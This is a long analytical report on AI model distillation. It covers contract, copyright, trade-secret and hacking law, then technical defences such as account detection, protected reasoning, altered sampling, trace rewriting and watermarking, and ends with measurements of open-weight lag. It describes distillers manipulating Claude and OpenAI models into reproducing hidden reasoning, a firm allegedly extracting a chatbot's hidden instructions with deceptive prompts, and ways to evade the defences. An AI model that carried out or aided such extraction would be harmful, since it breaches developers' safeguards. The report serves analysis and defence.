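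Courts disagree about when a company can use a contract to restrict copying of material in which it holds no copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought a database of telephone listings and resold them online in breach of the licence. A federal appeals court enforced the licence even though it assumed the listings had no copyright. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a different appeals court rejected a contract claim by a website that accused Google of copying its transcriptions of song lyrics. The website didn't own the songs, and the court treated its claim as essentially a copyright claim.

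A developer would argue that its case is closer to *ProCD*, and that it objects to customers building a rival, whereas copyright concerns copying. This argument is reasonable, but it draws attention to the clause's restriction on competition. Henderson and Lemley expect anti-competitive clauses to do even worse in court than clauses against harmful uses.

A contract also binds only the people who made it. SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from resellers, but the purchase by itself did not bind it to Anthropic's terms. Likewise, downloading ChatGPT conversations from a public website does not alone bind anyone to OpenAI's terms. The seller may have broken Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic could in principle sue a buyer for inducing the breach, but it would need to prove that the buyer knew about the ban and caused the seller to break it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier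 AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers these purchases harder to stop than direct attacks.

The contracts also have a gap after they end, because neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's list of surviving clauses includes the ban on competing models. Suppose a follower collects a million answers, closes its account and only then trains on them. Anthropic could argue that the follower broke the terms by collecting the answers for that purpose. Anthropic's contract also preserves any clause that must outlast the contract to serve that clause's purpose. OpenAI's list has no such catch-all, and its ban covers using the output, which in this example happens only after the contract ends. A follower's lawyers would certainly raise this gap, though a judge might well find a reason to enforce the ban anyway.

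### What a developer could recover

Even if Anthropic won, it might recover very little. Its contract limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and it excludes lost profits. At list prices for Opus 4.6, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges from April to June would have cost between $2.6 million and $6.5 million, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, four-fifths of them input. Damages at that limit would only double the price of the data. Spread over 25,000 accounts, the limit comes to about $100 to $260 each. An account that used only free trial credits has paid no fees, so its limit would be zero.

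The fake accounts might let Anthropic avoid this limit. California law, which governs the contract for customers outside Europe, does not let companies limit their liability for fraud or wilful injury. But the state's supreme court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that this rule doesn't apply when the only claim is breach of contract, so Anthropic would have to prove deception as a wrong separate from the breach.

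OpenAI's contract is better suited to suing a distiller. It lets OpenAI claim lost profits from a customer that breaks the ban, and removes the limit on liability for wilful misconduct. However, OpenAI would have to prove how many customers it lost because of distillation, and how many it would have lost anyway to the follower's own engineering. Outside researchers have not managed to separate the two effects.

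Under SpaceXSI's terms, claims expire two years and a day after the event, even if the company had no way of knowing about it. If a distillation campaign stayed hidden for longer than that, the company could not bring a contract claim over it.

Collecting money from a Chinese company is also difficult, although arbitration may help. China has joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts enforce arbitration awards made in other member countries. No such treaty covers American court judgments in China. Anthropic's customers outside Europe must arbitrate in San Francisco, so Anthropic could take an award to a Chinese court. The court could still refuse to enforce it on public policy grounds, which seems a serious risk because the Chinese government has called the accusations groundless.

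### Copyright, trade secrets and hacking law

Copyright gives the leader even less protection. US law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so nobody owns the copyright in text that Claude writes by itself. If a customer substantially reworks Claude's code, any copyright in the result belongs to the customer, not to the leader. Chinese law could even favour the follower. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man owned the copyright in a picture he had made with an AI image generator, because he had chosen and refined the prompts.

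The developers have also given away most of any rights they might have in their models' answers. OpenAI and SpaceXSI assign those rights to the customer, and Google does not claim ownership. Anthropic assigns them only if the customer complies with its terms, so in a country where developers did own their models' answers, it could argue that a distiller had never acquired the rights.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that model weights qualify for copyright either. This matters a lot for open-weight licences such as Meta's and xAI's, which set conditions on weights that the companies may have no exclusive right to license. It has little effect on distillation of a closed model, since the follower never copies the weights.

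Trade secret law is more promising for part of what followers took. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company can sue someone who obtains its secrets by improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. But a model's ordinary answers are not secret, because the developer sells them to anyone who pays. Anthropic's contract classifies these answers as the customer's confidential information.

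The case for treating hidden reasoning as secret is much stronger. Anthropic encrypts it, and DeepSeek and Moonshot got it by tricking Claude into writing it out. The two companies could reply that anything Claude writes in response to a request is an output, and that the contract gives outputs to the customer. Anthropic could answer that the contract does so only if the customer complies with its terms. No court seems to have ruled on this.

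In the closest lawsuit, filed in February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence alleged that its rival Pathway Medical used deceptive prompts to extract the hidden instructions that guide OpenEvidence's chatbot. The suit concerns those instructions rather than training data. People at OpenEvidence wrote them, so the company could identify a specific secret. A developer would have more trouble identifying one in millions of reasoning traces that a model produced on request.

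The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break this law merely by misusing information they had a right to obtain. A paying customer who trains on Claude's answers is in much the same position.

A company that returns under false names after a ban is easier to sue. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a start-up broke the hacking law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Anthropic could make a similar argument against a follower that knew it was unwelcome and opened thousands of accounts anyway. The argument would be stronger if Anthropic had first sent the company a letter withdrawing all permission, because a direct refusal is better evidence than a general ban in the terms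 of service.

Developers can restrict access without going to court. Anthropic's terms let it suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the ban, and SpaceXSI may block particular requests or replies without notice. These measures cut off new answers, but the follower keeps everything it has already collected. A follower with 25,000 accounts can also lose many of them before it has to stop.

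### What governments have done

Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid, rather than companies through their terms. A statute could close several of the gaps. It could apply to someone who buys transcripts and set damages regardless of how many customers the developer lost.

The US government has made many accusations but does not appear to have created a general legal ban on distillation. The White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 states the administration's view and can direct federal agencies, but it can't make distillation a crime or give Anthropic a right to sue. The agencies' joint advisory in September has no legal force against the companies it names either.

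Members of the House introduced the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act in April 2026, and it is still a bill. If the current Congress does not pass it before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

The government does not seem to have sanctioned anyone specifically for distillation. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 would allow it, since it lets the president sanction foreign companies for significant theft of US trade secrets. But this again requires a trade secret, and the government would probably have to build its case around hidden reasoning because ordinary answers would be hard to describe as secrets.

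The Commerce Department can also put a company on its Entity List, which makes it illegal to export controlled American technology to that company without a licence. It listed SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang and Zhipu in January 2025 over support for China's military. Both companies still obtained Claude's answers, according to Anthropic's September report. Listing Moonshot or Alibaba would do little to stop distillation, but it could make chips harder for them to get, and a shortage of chips limits a follower more than a shortage of answers does.

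Export controls can also apply to a model instead of a company. They led Anthropic to withdraw Fable for part of the summer of 2026. Withdrawing a model completely stops new distillation of it, but also cuts off paying customers, so a leader is unlikely to welcome withdrawal as a permanent defence.

Martindale reported on 18 September that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain Chinese AI models. No specific measure appears to have followed. China could retaliate under its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which allows it to freeze assets and forbid business with foreign companies. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so retaliation would probably hurt American companies with factories or customers there more than it would hurt Anthropic.

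### The charge of hypocrisy

The companies that forbid others to train on their models' answers built those models on other people's writing, much of it used without permission. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in defending this practice as fair use while trying to stop others from doing the same. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) opens with this passage and connects it to the many copyright lawsuits against AI developers.

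Anthropic gives two reasons for its ban. The first is that models trained on Claude's outputs may lack Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic can't monitor how people use them. The second is that it objects to customers using its investment to build direct competitors.

Safety is a weak justification for the rule. Anthropic allows classifiers trained on Claude's outputs, although they also lack Claude's safeguards. It forbids training a rival chatbot on those outputs even if the developer takes more care over safety than Anthropic does. General-purpose models are the most dangerous kind, but a ban based on a model's abilities or its developer's precautions would address that danger better than one based on competition.

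The commercial argument is stronger. A follower that distils Claude offers customers a substitute for Claude, while a novel that Claude learned from still offers readers something Claude does not. Some courts have made a similar distinction. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a federal judge held that training a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries was not fair use, partly because the tool competed with the source. A few months later, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another judge held that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use. Authors and newspapers argue that AI models do harm their markets, however, and the dispute is far from settled.

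Developers can also point out that their customers agreed to the ban, while most text on the web came with no such agreement, though many websites do have terms against collecting their content. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, accusing it of taking users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms. If Anthropic wins by showing that copyright law overrides Reddit's contract, followers can use the same argument against Anthropic's own terms, whereas a win for Reddit on its contract would make Anthropic's ban on distillation easier to enforce.

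Contracts also determine who may learn from ordinary use of a model. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that lasting advantage in AI comes less from single outputs than from learning that builds up through training and feedback. Anthropic and OpenAI promise not to train on business customers' content by default, so with those customers neither side may freely learn from the other. Google's 2024 API terms were less balanced, since Google could use prompts and answers from its free service to develop its own models, but users of that service could not use it to develop competing ones.

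A ban can affect people even if no court would enforce it. Lambert recalls that American academics and open model builders worried a great deal about these clauses until the worry faded later in 2024. During those years, the bans restrained people who took them seriously but probably did little to stop a company willing to open fake accounts. At present, a developer risks very little by including a clause it expects a court to reject. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes that the law should void problematic terms and penalise companies for accumulating unenforceable ones.

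### Whether a ban on building rivals is lawful

California voids contracts that stop anyone from carrying on a lawful business, but in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) the state's supreme court decided that a restriction between two businesses is void only if it harms competition more than it helps. Anthropic's clause is much milder than an ordinary agreement not to compete, because customers may build any rival as long as they don't use Claude to do it. A court would probably uphold the clause in today's market.

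The clause becomes more restrictive as AI does more of the work of building models. Suppose most programmers come to depend on agents, and every developer of a good closed agent forbids using it to build rival models. A start-up that obeyed these contracts would have to write its software by hand or rely on open-weight agents, while the leaders used their own best models. A restriction that mattered little in 2023, when models wrote mediocre code, could by then keep competitors that obey it out of the market.

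US antitrust law is unlikely to help such a start-up much. A company acting alone can generally choose its customers unless it has, or is close to having, a monopoly, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have strong competitors. The start-up would have a slightly better chance under European law. In *Delimitis* (1991), a case about a pub tied to one brewery, the European Court of Justice held that many similar contracts can together close off a market even if no single one would. The developers' best defence would be that good open-weight models are available under permissive licences, so a newcomer could use those instead.

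The leaders would take more legal risk by acting together. They can easily justify sharing evidence about fake accounts, but an agreement to refuse the same honest customers because they might become rivals would look like a group boycott, which US courts judge much more severely than one company's decision about whom to serve.

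## Technical defences against distillation

A follower that ignores a contract still needs answers from the leader's model, and the leader controls how that model responds. The leader can close suspicious accounts, hide the model's reasoning, alter the model's text so that another model trained on it learns less, or mark the text so that a model trained on it can be recognised later. Developers say that they police accounts and hide reasoning. They have said much less about altering or marking text, so the evidence on those defences comes mostly from academic experiments with small models.

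### Finding a campaign among ordinary customers

In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring some API customers to verify their identity with a government document before using its most advanced models. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a follower would need 25,000 people's documents to verify 25,000 organisations in that time. An identity check helps much less when a distiller uses a real customer's account. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys among the distillers' tools.

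Limiting how much each account can use the model doesn't help much either. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges in spring 2026, spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, come to about 26 per account per day. A programmer's coding agent can make that many requests in an hour. (If Anthropic closed many of the accounts along the way, the others must have been busier.)

To detect distillation, developers look for accounts that behave alike. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its full reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set.

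Followers try to make this pattern harder to detect. Anthropic reported in February that one reseller network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. The network also replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them, so a ban is only useful if it comes quickly. By October Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began, according to 许. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. An account making that many in two hours would have to send nearly ten requests a minute, which is much easier to notice.

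### Protecting hidden reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning from customers is difficult because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Claude's API therefore sends the reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software sends it back with the next request. Moonshot and DeepSeek moved this encrypted reasoning into a new conversation and got Claude to write it out.

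OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began in the first week of July 2026. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing their protected reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into its databases.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the company's main countermeasure. The API now checks that encrypted reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, removes the reasoning and lets Claude continue without it. On several recent models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it, so a follower can't move its collected conversations to new accounts after a ban. Older Claude models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones, which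 prevents a follower from passing that reasoning to a model with weaker safeguards.

The check on edited conversations covers every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there, but older accounts remain exempt on models that are still good to distil from.

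Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as requests to translate it. 许 reports that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests.

OpenAI now also removes hidden reasoning when a customer edits an earlier message. According to O'Shei, its classifiers check the text that a model sends to outside tools, since that text could leak the reasoning. OpenAI tests its defences with simulated attacks, which succeeded 54.0% of the time against September's GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against November's GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) describes both figures as averages from internal tests.

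If real attacks succeeded at these rates, a follower would need about 185,000 attempts to get 100,000 reasoning traces from the older model and 50 million to get them from the newer one. But OpenAI can test only the attacks it has thought of or seen, so the low rate is weak evidence of how often a new method would succeed. Followers have already found at least one method that surprised the developers.

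### What Anthropic's October results measure

In October Anthropic said that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This is the best published evidence that defences work against real followers, though Anthropic describes it as early. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a campaign that got past both the account checks and the classifier would make the reduction look larger than it was.

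A fall in extracted tokens doesn't show that a rival's model is weaker. Followers keep everything they collected before the defences improved, and they may have had more than they needed. Alibaba's three months of exchanges could have given it roughly 8 to 19 times as much training data as Olmo 3's entire fine-tuning set. A tenfold cut would still leave about one to two times that set, but a hundredfold cut would leave less than a fifth of it, which would probably make the follower's model worse.

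Followers can also train on summaries of a model's reasoning. In Anthropic's own test, summaries still produced a useful coding agent (71.8%, against 80.4% with full reasoning). Measuring the defences' effect on rivals would require comparing models that followers trained before and after the defences were introduced, which would be difficult because so many other things change between models.

The defences also cost Anthropic what it calls meaningful revenue, because it turned away distillers who would have bought trillions of tokens. At the list price of Opus 4.6, each trillion tokens would have brought in about $9 million if four-fifths of them were input. 许 reports that Anthropic complained that the industry has an incentive to do nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

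### Altering the choice of words

A leader could instead keep serving distillers but give them text altered to make it poor training data. But the leader usually can't tell which customers are distillers, so every customer gets the altered text.

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token. Allouah and colleagues show that it is approximately a case of a general rule:

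p′ᵢ = pᵢ exp(−λvᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−λvⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's normal probability for token i, and p′ᵢ is the altered one. The value vᵢ estimates how much training on that token would improve a student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the two probabilities are equal.

The leader doesn't have the follower's student, so it estimates vᵢ with a small model of its own, called a proxy. It works out which small change to the proxy's weights would make the proxy worse at a set of test problems, then compares the proxy's predictions before and after that change:

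vᵢ = [ln q(i; θ) − ln q(i; θ + εg)] / ε

In this formula, q is the proxy's probability for the token, θ is the proxy's weights, g is the harmful direction and ε is a small number. If a token becomes less likely when the proxy gets worse, learning to write it probably makes a model better. The method gives that token a positive value, and the teacher writes it less often.

Suppose the teacher is solving a maths problem and has three candidates for the next word. The numbers are invented.

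| Next word | Normal probability | Value to a student (v) | Altered, λ = 0.3 | Altered, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multiply | 0.60 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| combine | 0.30 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| perhaps | 0.10 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

With the weak setting, the teacher still usually writes "multiply". With the strong one, "multiply" becomes the least likely of the three words. This happens at every token, and honest customers read the same text as the distiller. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that settings strong enough to hinder a student often make the text unnatural or incoherent.

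### Sharing random numbers between accounts

Diao and colleagues designed lossless anti-distillation sampling (May 2026) to avoid this drawback. It leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged and controls only the random numbers that pick each token. Normally every request gets new random numbers, but the same prompt with the same random numbers always gives the same answer.

Under the new method, the server sorts prompts into groups with similar meanings and counts each account's prompts in each group. It generates the random numbers from the group, the count and a secret key. One account's first and second questions about quadratic equations therefore get unrelated numbers, and the answers it receives vary as much as usual. But every account's first such question gets the same numbers.

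This makes extra accounts much less useful. If a follower uses 50 accounts to ask the same hard question 20 times each, it gets the same 20 attempts 50 times over instead of 1,000 different ones. If the teacher solves the problem once in 100 tries, 20 attempts have only an 18% chance of including a correct answer, while 1,000 separate attempts would almost certainly include one.

Diao and colleagues also prove a more general result, for a simplified version without prompts, about the gap between a student's error on its training data and its error on new data. With K accounts that each make T requests, the usual bound on this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). When the accounts share random numbers, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so the bound for 100 accounts is the same as for one, and ten times looser than usual. In experiments with a large Qwen teacher and three students of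 7 or 8 billion weights, the method lowered the students' scores in maths and programming.

A follower could respond by giving each account a different subject, so that its accounts rarely share a group. That would make each account's traffic narrower and perhaps easier to spot. The defence is also "lossless" only for each user taken separately. If 30 pupils make the same essay request, and it is each pupil's first on that subject, they will all get the same essay.

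### Rewriting the reasoning

Ma and colleagues let the teacher model reason normally, then have a second model rewrite its reasoning trace before anyone sees it. The rewritten trace must keep the correct answer and still make sense to a reader. To choose the rewriter's instructions, they had a language model propose many, trained small proxy students on the rewritten traces, and kept the instructions that reduced the students' performance most.

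The students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, and their accuracy was up to 61.3% lower than with the original traces. More capable students lost more accuracy, possibly because they learned the corrupted reasoning better. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH.

That improvement probably wouldn't carry over to a leader. The teacher was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights and the rewriter was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so a much larger model was correcting a small one's mistakes. A company protecting its strongest model has no stronger one to do the rewriting. It would also have to pay to run a second model on every trace.

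### Students that adapt

Researchers usually test a defence on a student model that trains equally on all of the teacher's outputs. Allouah and colleagues argue that developers learn very little from such a test, because a real follower inspects its data and changes its methods when the data is bad. A defence that works only against a student that doesn't check its data is likely to lead to an endless cycle in which followers adjust and developers start again.

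Their adaptive student makes one change. It keeps a small set of problems with good solutions, which any serious follower has, and at each training step works out how its weights should move to do better on them. It then scores each of the teacher's traces by how far training on that trace would push the weights the same way. The share of attention that a trace gets is

w = exp(ηv) / Σ exp(ηv′)

where v is the trace's score, η sets how selective the student is, and the sum runs over the scores v′ of all the traces in the batch. With η = 1, four traces that score 2, 1, 0 and −3 get 66%, 24%, 9% and 0.4% of the weight, where a careless student would give each 25%. One low-scoring trace in the paper begins a problem about a spaceship sensibly and then repeats the word "raiding" over and over. The adaptive student mostly ignores it.

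Reweighting the data they already had, without sending new requests, raised students' accuracy by about half against the strongest existing defences. A follower that also filtered the data or sent new requests could do better, so Allouah and colleagues treat the measured leakage as a minimum.

They also propose blending the teacher's probabilities with those of a small proxy, which needs less computation. The blended text avoids words to which the teacher gives a much higher probability than the proxy does. In the earlier coffee example, an equal blend of teacher and student would raise the chance of "bucket" from 1.6% to 4.2%. Against careless students, the blend looked clearly weaker than the defences that need more computation, but much of the difference disappeared against adaptive ones. It also produced more readable traces, and its overhead on GSM8K was about 1.6 times the teacher's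 running time, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative.

Ma and colleagues tested trace rewriting against two adaptive followers. One paraphrased the traces before training, and the other gave more weight to the most informative steps within each trace. Both followers' students ended up worse than a student trained directly on the rewritten traces. This is encouraging for the defence, but in neither test could the student choose between whole traces, as it can in Allouah's. Choosing may not help much if the rewriter has damaged every trace in a similar way. Allouah and colleagues also found that trace rewriting can make the traces considerably less readable.

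Ma and colleagues also did not try reinforcement learning after distillation, which any serious follower would use. In the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning removed most of the handicap of training on reconstructed reasoning. It might do the same for a student model trained on rewritten traces.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark can help a leader prove that distillation happened, but it doesn't prevent it. Many text watermarks make a model slightly favour a secret set of words. Diao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that a student model picks up this preference from the teacher's text, and that a statistical test can detect it even when only a small part of the training data was watermarked.

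Ma and colleagues use a secret association instead. In 10% of the reasoning traces, the rewriter inserts a statement that links a trigger to an unrelated target. Later, the leader puts the trigger into questions for the suspected student and checks whether the target appears in its replies. The table shows how often each method detected its mark after 20 questions, in 100 trials per student. The false alarms come from models never trained on the teacher's text.

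| Method | Llama, 8 billion weights | Llama, 3 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret association | 100% | 99% | 100% | 0–2% |
| Favoured words | 0% | 0% | 88% | 0–1% |
| Replacement with synonyms | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99–100% |

The synonym method is useless as evidence of distillation because it gives a positive result for every model. The poor result for favoured words doesn't contradict the 2024 finding, since detecting a weak statistical preference may take far more text than 20 replies.

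The secret association also survived three attempts to remove it, all of which made the student worse at maths. One attempt, however, deleted the text around every equals sign, which would ruin any maths solution. A patient follower might search for odd, irrelevant statements and remove only those. Honest customers who read the traces would see these statements too.

A positive watermark test shows that text from the leader's model got into the student's training data, but not who put it there. The watermarked text could have come from web pages, which is how DeepSeek said OpenAI's answers got into its training data. A company accused of running thousands of fake accounts would offer the same explanation, so the test is most useful alongside account records.

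### What honest users pay

Anthropic's check on edited conversations breaks some legitimate software, because programs often shorten a long conversation to save money, insert reminders, or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic now offers its own versions of some of these functions, but developers have to update their programs to use them. Developers who drop the affected reasoning may pay for significantly more output tokens. But keeping conversations unchanged lets the API reuse stored prompts more often, which is faster and cheaper.

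Even a false positive rate below 0.1% can affect honest users, because an agent can make many requests. If each of 1,000 honest requests had an independent 0.1% chance of setting off the classifier, the chance of at least one mistake would be 63%. The true rate is below 0.1%, and mistakes probably cluster in particular kinds of work, so most users will notice fewer mistakes than this calculation suggests, and a few will notice more.

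Honest requests can also make up a large share of what the classifier blocks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a real extraction attempt, and the classifier blocks 90% of those attempts and at most 0.1% of honest requests. In a million requests, it would block 900 real attempts and up to 999 honest requests, and Anthropic charges for both.

O'Shei objects most to the loss of visible reasoning. Customers pay for reasoning tokens, and the reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. A company that can see the reasoning may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something important. Summaries preserve some of this warning, but customers have to trust that they include the signs of trouble.

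### Ways around the defences

Followers can still buy transcripts from resellers. On models where the encrypted reasoning is bound to one account, a buyer can't use that part of a transcript but can still read the answers, code and tool use. The transcripts come from real customers doing their work, so the requests may contain no suspicious pattern for Anthropic to find.

Followers can also switch to a different teacher model. 许 reports Anthropic's warning that attackers will move to less protected models unless other developers and the platforms that host models build similar defences. Lambert writes in Interconnects that followers can do much of their data processing through many different APIs, although one of them tends to be best. A follower that loses access to the best teacher therefore loses some quality, but can probably still do most of the processing.

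None of these defences targets research advice. A follower can get such advice through ordinary answers to a single account, and it is useful even if those answers would make poor training data.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in these defences, because a follower can run one privately and, with a model such as R1, read its complete reasoning. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best public closed models, so followers would still have good models to distil even if the defences of Claude and GPT were perfect. Such defences might slow the improvement of open-weight models, though, because some of their developers are companies that Anthropic caught distilling Claude.

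## How long a lead lasts when models are released or withheld

The estimate that open-weight models are only about three months behind the best public closed ones depends heavily on how one measures a lag. The usual method is to take the follower's best score today and find when the leader first reached it:

lag = t − s

Here t is today's date and s is the date the leader first had a model that good. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and the first Chinese model to beat it came out in May 2024, so Chinese developers were then 14 months behind.

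### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

No single test works for this over several years, because models eventually answer nearly every question correctly. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's general ability and on two properties of the test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − d)))

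C is the model's ability, d is the ability at which a model would score 50%, and a sets how steeply scores rise around that point. On an invented test with d = 150 and a = 0.2, a model at 150 would score 50%, one at 155 would score 73%, and one at 160 would score 88%. Epoch AI estimates C, d and a together from every result it has, so it can compare two models even if they haven't taken the same tests. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

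In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) used early results to put Kimi K3 at about 155.5, between GPT-5.3-Codex (released 5 February 2026) and GPT-5.4 Pro (released 5 March). Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, 5.3 months after the last American model it had matched and 4.4 months after the first one it had not.

| Comparison | Period | Lag on the ECI |
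|---|---|---|
| Chinese models with US models | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models with closed ones | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight models with closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3 with US models | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The averages in the first three rows come from Epoch AI. Chinese models lag by seven months and open-weight models by only three or four, even though Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason for the difference is that Meta made some of the best open-weight models before mid-2024, when Chinese developers were further behind.

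The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has matched another. For its 2026 figure, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the test results and counted an open-weight model as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This generous rule gave a lag of four months. The lag rose to six months when Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score.

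The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the frontier between January and May 2026. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

In October, SCSP gave scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, a gap of about 4.3 months of progress at the same rate. In July, scaling01 had the two models at about 160 and 155.5, so the gap hardly changed although both scores rose. Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as new results come in, so only scores from the same date are comparable.

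### Whether catch-up is getting faster

The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the lead of closed models over open-weight ones is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras and chose a set of tests for each. They measured how long open-weight models took to pass each era's first important closed model, and found that this time roughly halved with each new era.

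The table adds a final column, which divides the catch-up time by the average interval between the leaders' model releases.

| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that passed it | Catch-up time | Interval between leaders' releases | Releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
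| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

Followers caught up faster in each successive era, but the leaders also released new models more often. In every era, open-weight developers took between two and three of the leaders' release intervals to catch up, and they took slightly more intervals in the latest era than in earlier ones.

The trend also rests on only three data points, and the choice of models affects it. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the agent tests, and an open-weight model took six months to pass GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time fell by only about 30% from the reasoning era.

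*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds instead that the gap has grown since January 2025. It counts the original R1 as having matched o1-preview on several tests after 4.3 months, while Cloutier and colleagues date the catch-up to May 2025, when the improved R1 passed o1-preview on their combined score. If followers took 4.3 months to catch up in the reasoning era and about five or six in the agent era, the catch-up time did not halve. The evidence that catch-up keeps getting faster is therefore weak, though open-weight models have clearly done much better since 2024 than in 2023.

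### Whether benchmarks flatter followers

Developers can train, deliberately or by accident, on tasks that closely resemble a public test. To check for this, the analysis of 17 benchmarks separated public tests from those whose questions are private. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

Some of that difference may come from how the private tests work. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have raised its models' scores. But these issues don't affect every private test, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively.

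Kimi K3's estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of test. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 estimated the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months, less than a third of K3's lag on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is very good at both. On FrontierMath, however, K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Moonshot's announcement compared K3 with other models on 35 benchmarks, none of which tested long documents or advanced mathematics.

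More recent results for particular skills also point to longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs (September 2026) and six to seven months in hacking (October 2026). Few developers are likely to have trained their models for the furniture test.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compared this estimate with the release of K3 ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But K3 rivalled American models on general benchmarks, and the October figure for hacking still falls within Amodei's range.

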